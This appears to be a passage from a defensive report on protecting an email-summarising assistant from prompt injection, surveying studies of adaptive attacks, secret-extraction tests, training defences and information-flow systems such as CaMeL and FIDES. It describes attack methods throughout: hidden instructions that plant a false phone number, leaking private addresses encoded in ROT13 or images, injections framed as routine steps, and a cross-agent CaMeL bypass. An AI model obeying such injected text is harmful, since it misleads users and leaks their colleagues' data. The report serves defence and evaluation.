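An earlier version of DataFilter, which worked without the user's request, blocked every attack on one benchmark by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. Such a filter could also delete "Please confirm the new date by calling 202-555-0142" from Dana's email, which is the sentence she most needs. The summariser would never read that sentence, and the summary would give no sign that anything was missing. An output filter can at least leave a note where it removed a number.

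Cleaning every text also takes time and can remove useful content when there is no attack. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, therefore clean a passage only when it seems to be driving a sensitive action, such as sending a message. They measure the influence of a passage X on an action Y by removing X from the context C:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A large value means the agent would be much less likely to take the action without the passage. The system divides this value by the action's length, and it cleans the passage if the passage's influence exceeds that of the user's request or comes within a chosen margin of it. Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero on two agent benchmarks, with speed and ordinary performance close to those of an undefended agent.

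This check suits an assistant that sends emails better than one that only summarises them. Displaying a summary is not a sensitive action, so the check wouldn't run. Extending it to summaries probably wouldn't work, because even an honest summary should depend more on the email than on the words "summarise this".

### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the summarising model to resist injections. SecAlign, the training method that left a Llama agent leaking in 32.5% of trials, did stop the kind of attack it was designed for. In a control test, Rahman and Kim injected a standard instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions and print a fixed phrase. The model without SecAlign training obeyed in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign model in none. The training did not carry over to injections that presented the leak as routine data handling.

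OpenAI addresses this by also training an attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that earns a reward when its injection works, while the models it attacks earn rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest runs of this type, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

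Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded in an automated exercise with none of OpenAI's external safeguards. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts in tests with stronger attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-Red or its training process produced many of these tests, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who works differently.

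A larger collection of attacks doesn't always give better training. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment with two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained a model on each collection, then attacked both models on 40 difficult tasks with methods not used in training. The most successful method worked on 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The researchers think PISmith had mostly reworded a few tricks.

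PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks on the hardened models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of 40 difficult tasks. One of the models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training.

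Most of this training concerns harmful or unrelated actions, but Dana needs a model that also ignores a false phone number in an otherwise accurate summary. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted comparable false details in 46.5% of summarising samples.

### What adaptive attackers did

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known adaptive tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In one method, a language model proposes injections, a program scores the target's responses, and the model rewrites the most promising attempts. The researchers also trained attack models by trial and error and ran a competition with more than 500 people.

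Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Three of the four detectors tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. For Meta SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign training approach, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

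Wang and colleagues report results for several defences on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks. Their figures for adaptive attacks come from a separate run that used a search method from Nasr and colleagues' study. PromptGuard is a small classifier, and PromptArmor uses another language model to find the injection, then deletes it.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
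|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| Spotlighting | 30.9% | 99% | 77.3% |
| Sandwich | 18.9% | 95% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0.4% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 0.0% | 83% | 79.4% |

The successful attacks often presented the attacker's aim as a step that the user's own task required. Nasr and colleagues saw this with the sandwich defence, Wang and colleagues with DataFilter, and Rahman and Kim with their reworded pages. Reminding the model of Dana's request does little to stop an injection framed as serving that request. Such injections are also hard for detectors to catch, because a made-up business procedure looks much like a real one.

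Wang and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic, though useful as a worst case. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, gave their search program the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails Dana can't see that score or her summary. But if her mail program is a commercial product, the attacker can open an account, send injections to their own inbox and revise them until one works. The fixed-attack figures are therefore too optimistic for a widely sold summariser, even if few attackers would achieve the adaptive-attack figures.

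Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) then tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in teams, shared notes and made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. They tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. This tests whether a model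 ignores injected instructions in general, not just whether it recognises dangerous ones, so it is more relevant to attacks that add a line to a summary.

When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, it resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. Against the same attacker, the other six models resisted in 1% to 10% of scenarios after 320 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario after 150 attempts, so a perfect score can result from a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external defences, so these results apply to the models alone, not to complete products.

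### Nine configurations over 500 rounds

Deep and colleagues, of the security-testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, compared input-side defences directly with an output filter. They gave a chatbot three secrets in its standing instructions: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An attacking program sent the chatbot ten messages per round. From the second round on, the program rewrote its five most successful attempts, analysed the chatbot's refusals and tried strategies it had seldom used. The chatbot and the attacking program both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

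A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each passage of at least seven consecutive words from its instructions. Any score above zero counted as a leak, and 0.9 counted as severe. In the first 25 rounds, most defences looked strong. Deep and colleagues then continued testing each defence until it had a severe leak or reached 500 rounds.

| Configuration | What it did | First severe leak |
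|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | Round 9 |
| Input sanitising | Blocked suspicious messages using fixed patterns and a second model | Round 39 |
| Security directives | Told the chatbot never to reveal credentials | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Put the user's message in tags and told the chatbot to treat it as data | Round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Ranked the standing instructions above the user's message | Round 247 |
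| Sandwich | Put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | Blocked responses containing text from the standing instructions | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | Combined the six defences above | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Combined the other five | None in 5,000 attacks |

The defences that failed usually failed abruptly. For many rounds the attacker got nothing or a few words of the instructions, then found a wording that extracted the secrets almost at once. With the sandwich defence, the highest score was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Short tests can't show how well a defence will withstand a persistent attacker.

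Deep and colleagues conclude that application code, rather than the model under attack, should enforce security. The experiment supports this for a secret that the application knows in advance and never needs to show. It gives much less support for preferring output filters in general.

### Why the filter's perfect score says less than it seems to

The filter and the leak score both searched for exact text. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if the chatbot had written a secret in base64 or ROT13, the filter would have let it through and the score would have recorded no leak. The filter would also have blocked nearly any response that the score could have counted, so a result of zero leaks was almost guaranteed.

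The last row of the table shows that without the output filter, the other five defences together leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a highest score of 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the 23 responses can have contained one in plain text, only the chatbot's name or pieces of its instructions. In that run, the five defences kept all three secrets out of plain text, just as the filter did, and adding the filter removed the lesser leaks.

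The attacks came from the person typing to the chatbot, who read every response. In Dana's case, the user is honest and the attacker can't see the result. Deep and colleagues didn't test removing hidden text from an email, marking a retrieved document or cleaning it with a model such as DataFilter. Their input sanitiser had to screen the user's own messages, so its early failure is weak evidence about those controls.

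The filter also had a complete list of what to protect, which no firm has in case A. A chatbot rarely has a good reason to recite its instructions, but Dana may sometimes ask for Lee's address. Deep and colleagues don't report testing how often the filter blocked useful responses.

The exact order in which the defences failed is uncertain, since Deep and colleagues report only one extended run for each defence that failed. In another run, security directives might well have failed before input sanitising. For the output filter and the full combination, the researchers describe three runs each, with 5,000 attacks per run. That makes 30,000 attacks, but they give the total as 15,000, so either they counted only one configuration or they made fewer runs than they describe.

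Swept AI sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends, and the abstract names the company's tools as a way to verify defences. The company therefore has an interest in showing that most defences fail, though this doesn't invalidate the failures.

In Rahman and Kim's experiment, by contrast, the input-side detector did better than the output filter. The detector caught all 80 reworded pages with no false alarms. It also flagged all 30 pages that told the model to disguise the secret with ROT13, a Caesar cipher or base32, while the output filter missed ROT13 every time, even with a decoder. The detector's task was easier because the request for the secret was still visible on the page, whereas the secret would be disguised in the output.

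Rahman and Kim call their detector's perfect score an upper bound because its prompt described the attack. They didn't test attacks revised to evade it. In each study, the control that performed best had an exact description of its target: a list of secrets for Deep and colleagues' filter, and a list of forbidden behaviours for Rahman and Kim's detector. Neither result shows how well a control would handle an unfamiliar phone number in a polite sentence.

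### What zero successes prove

Rahman and Kim's test of the ChatGPT product produced no leaks in 48 trials. To estimate how high the true rate could still be, they used the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion. With no successes in n trials, its upper limit simplifies to:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84, so with 48 trials the upper limit on the attack success rate is 3.84 / 51.84, or 7.4%. If the true rate were that high and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. The test is good evidence that the attacks usually fail, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

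| Result | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 48 | 7.4% |
| 0 of 129 | 2.9% |
| 0 of 381 | 1.0% |
| 0 of 5,000 | 0.08% |
| 0 of 15,000 | 0.03% |
| 0 of 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row applies to a result for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attacks on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The limit counts each scenario as one trial and applies to scenarios like those in the test, not to email summaries.

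The last two rows cover both possible trial totals for Swept AI's filter. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even the larger total puts an upper bound only on the rate of leaks that the score could detect, which excludes encoded secrets.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker who learns from each failure. If Deep and colleagues had stopped testing the sandwich defence at round 250, they would have recorded no severe leaks in 2,500 attacks, which gives an upper limit of 0.15%. The attacker got the secrets 27 rounds later, even though one severe leak in about 2,770 attacks is well within that limit.

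A published score should include a description of the attacker. VentureBeat warns against comparing a robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks with a 31.5% success rate for an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. The first measures resistance to a fixed list of attacks, and the second measures how often an attacker who kept adjusting succeeded, so subtracting one from 100% doesn't make them comparable. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

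### The two sides on Dana's email

| Situation | Input-side controls | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, instruction and number both hidden | Removing hidden text prevents it | A source check removes the number |
| Case A, instruction and number both visible | Marking, detection, cleaning or training may stop it | A source check keeps the number and labels it unfamiliar |
| Case B, addresses in plain text | Removing hidden text prevents it if the instruction is hidden | An exact-match filter or source check removes them |
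| Case B, addresses encoded in an image | A detector may still recognise the instruction | Text matching may miss them, but deleting the image stops the leak |
| False deadline from hidden text | Removing hidden text prevents it | Comparison with the visible email can catch it |
| Supplier's request omitted because of hidden text | Removing hidden text prevents it | A filter can't restore it |
| Phone number miscopied by the model | No effect | A source check removes it |
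| Mistakes on harmless email | A cleaner may delete a request, and a detector may block the whole email | A filter may delete a genuine number, but can leave a note |

Input-side controls work better than output filters against injections that change the substance of a summary, because they can keep the model from reading the injected text. Output filters work better when developers can specify exactly what must not appear in the summary. They also catch mistakes unrelated to an attack, such as a miscopied digit.

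The delay depends more on whether a control uses a model or simple rules than on whether it runs on the input or the output. Removing hidden text and running a source check need no model call, so Dana would barely notice either. DataFilter adds about half a second, while a second model that judges the finished summary can take from under a second to two minutes. An input-side model also has to read the attacker's text, while an output judge can avoid most of it.

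For Dana's summariser, the two simple rules should come first. Together they stop most forms of the hidden paragraph and remove details that the visible email doesn't contain, provided the application correctly identifies what is visible. They don't stop an attacker who writes openly in a long thread. A detector or a well-trained model makes that attack less likely to succeed, and the label "not in your supplier records" gives Dana a reason to check the number before she calls.

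## Keeping private data away from the model that reads untrusted text

The controls described so far still give one model access to both the supplier's email and everything else the summariser can open. If an injection gets past the input-side controls, the output filter has to recognise private data in the result, possibly in an encoding nobody anticipated. If the developer keeps private data away from the model that reads the email, the filter has much less to catch.

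### Limiting what the summariser can open

The simplest way is to give the summariser only the supplier's email, so that its input doesn't include Lee's address. Dana loses nothing, because a summary of one email doesn't need the rest of the mailbox.

Larger assistants usually have the same access as their user. Microsoft lets firms narrow Copilot's access by attaching sensitivity labels to data and setting rules for how that data is used, including rules that stop Copilot summarising certain files. Labels work better for a salary spreadsheet than for an email address that a colleague mentioned in an ordinary message, because nobody would think to label the message.

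Some requests cover many messages, for example if Dana asks which suppliers have announced delays. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each document to a separate copy of the model. In the paper's example, an assistant looks for this month's invoices, and each copy answers only yes or no about its own file. An injection in one file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't change how the assistant treats the other files. This protection depends on limiting the answers to yes or no. If each copy returned a paragraph and another model combined them, one of the paragraphs could carry an injection to that model.

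### A planner and a reader

An assistant that also sends messages can avoid letting injected instructions choose its actions by fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to the boss. Before the model sees any calendar entry, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. An injection in the calendar can't add a second email, but it can change what the boss receives.

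The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, goes further by using two models. The planner sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The reader sees the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes data between them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work through a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack:

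1. The planner calls the email tool. The orchestrator stores the emails in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise that variable. The orchestrator stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the recipient's name and the name of the second variable. The orchestrator inserts the text as it sends the message.

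An injection in an email can spoil the summary, for example by making it blank, but it can't add a recipient because the model that chooses recipients never reads the injection. In Rahman and Kim's one-step test, the split that stopped the reworded attacks still produced an adequate summary in nine of ten clean runs.

The reader can still leak any private data it receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that answers an email using information from the user's recent messages. If the reader gets both the email and the messages, an injection can make it hide private data in the draft, perhaps in non-printing characters, and the planner will pass the draft on without reading it.

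*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another gap that researchers at Google DeepMind found. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner has to get the address from the reader, and an injection in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

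The DeepMind researchers addressed this with CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. Since Bob's address came from notes that an attacker could have edited, the interpreter treats it as untrusted, and a rule on the email tool can refuse it as a recipient or ask the user. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the tags that make this possible, which record each value's sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy uses these tags to allow or deny it.

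### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a security method that dates from the 1970s. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses a version simple enough to work through by hand. The program stores its labels for internal use, unlike the notes that Dana's summariser might show beside a phone number.

The program first labels each incoming item x with an origin, either trusted or untrusted, and an audience A(x) of permitted readers. The private values on the exact-match filter's list have audiences too. A reasonable audience for an email is its sender and recipients.

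The program then carries the labels through each operation. If a tool or a model makes z from x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

A(z) = A(x) ∩ A(y)

The result z counts as trusted only if x and y are both trusted.

Finally, the program checks the labels before it sends anything. A tool call may send z to a set of recipients R only if every recipient is in z's audience, R ⊆ A(z). For consequential actions, such as a payment, the program can also require that the call not depend on untrusted data.

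In case B, Lee sent both private addresses to Dana and Mei in an older message, and the summariser gives the model this message along with the supplier's email.

| Data | Origin | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Dana and the supplier |
| Lee's older message | Trusted | Dana, Lee and Mei |
| The summary made from all three | Untrusted | Dana |

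The "Related contacts" line still appears on Dana's screen, but the program won't put the summary in a reply to the supplier, who is not in the summary's audience, or send it to the attacker's server.

Encoding the addresses doesn't help the attacker, because the program labels the model's output according to what the model read, whatever characters it wrote. A ROT13 copy of Lee's address has the same audience as the plain address, and the program doesn't have to detect or decode it. Rahman and Kim recommend this kind of tracking for applications that can't restrict their destinations to a fixed list. They note that it needs a record of each value's origin, which a finished product doesn't expose to outsiders, so the product's developer has to build in the tracking.

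The developer also has to decide what counts as sending data. FIDES checks tool calls but treats the response to the user as harmless, so the application must remove externally hosted images from the response or treat each one as a message to its host. Labels disappear if Dana copies the summary into a mail program that doesn't track them.

The main drawback is that the labels are too restrictive. If the summary says only that the chairs will be late, it still gets the audience "Dana", because the program can't determine which parts of the input the model used. The assistant would need Dana's approval to send even that sentence back to the supplier. If the reader had received only the supplier's email, the audience would have included the supplier, so limiting the reader's access also makes the labels less restrictive.

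### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o as the model, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. That last result is due in good part to the test's set-up. The researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a firm has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

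The checks also stopped the agents completing some legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates with no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Once the ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, the checks block most consequential actions. FIDES avoids some of these restrictions by keeping untrusted text in variables that its planner doesn't open. If the planner needs information about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting, it can get a yes-or-no answer from the reader model. FIDES did worse on the travel tasks partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of those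 tasks.

Other teams have found that CaMeL, too, is very secure but prevents many tasks from being completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds, learning only how often it worked. Across five models and three of AgentDojo's four settings, the attacker succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8% of the time. The models completed 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 63% to 90% without it. The rewritten attacks did hardly any better against CaMeL than the fixed ones, as expected, because its defence doesn't depend on an injection's wording.

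Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a 2026 system that four of them helped to develop. It accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value traces back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of ordinary tasks, against 26.3% for CaMeL and 66.7% with no defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against ROPE and never against CaMeL.

CaMeL lowers task completion partly because it has to write its program before it sees any tool's output. Stronger models are better at this. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that an agent divides among four other agents. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

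They also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL, so an injection in the database could not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as coming from the user. As a result, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

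Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo that they split among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test doesn't measure how much CaMeL adds to that model. The weakness would matter to Dana if her summariser passed its summaries to a second assistant that drafts replies. That assistant would have to receive each summary as data, not as instructions.

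### Asking the user to approve

Some tasks have to combine private and untrusted data. If the supplier asks who will receive the chairs, the assistant can't answer without giving an outsider a colleague's details. The labels block that reply just as they would block data theft, so the program has to refuse or ask Dana.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how often an agent has to ask. Their system, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules, so that it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

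| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of simple website tasks such as posting a comment, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and blocked every attack, because the planner never had to read what other people had written.

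PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text instead of approving each action based on it. An email containing ten tasks then requires one decision instead of ten, but that decision is riskier. If Dana endorsed the supplier's email, she would also be endorsing the hidden paragraph, so the program should remove hidden text before it asks. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar shortcut for releasing private data because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

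They assume that a person would stop every harmful action that reaches them, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on that. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts start approving them without much thought. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. Few of the developers in Anthropic's test refused a clearly dangerous command. None of these findings is about how carefully people check emails drafted by an assistant. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in non-printing characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, and checking a draft is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

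A firm can test how carefully its staff review requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long people take to approve a request and how often they edit or reject one. It also describes occasionally showing reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal to see whether they notice. The system blocks this proposal before it takes effect.

The labels can make the question more informative than "Send this email?" The program could show Dana a notice that the draft draws on a message only she, Lee and Mei have seen, and that the draft is about to go to the supplier. An injection can't change that notice if the program writes it from the labels.

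### The attacker's phone number

In case A, the attacker's number is already in the email, so the reader can copy it into the summary without private data or tools. The system still follows its plan when the planner requests a summary, the reader writes one with the "Support contact" line, and the orchestrator displays it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in CaMeL's security, along with trust in the user's initial prompt and side channels. Costa and colleagues found attacks that changed only text, without altering the agent's plan or breaching confidentiality, and did not count them as real successes. That is reasonable for an agent whose main risk is a harmful action, but for a summariser it leaves out case A.

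The labels also can't distinguish the false number, 202-555-0199, from the supplier's real one, because both came from the same email and are marked untrusted. A rule that displayed only trusted text would block every summary of an outside email.

Case A therefore still needs the source check and the label for unfamiliar numbers. Both are easy to add to this design because the orchestrator already holds Dana's request, the original email and the summary separately.
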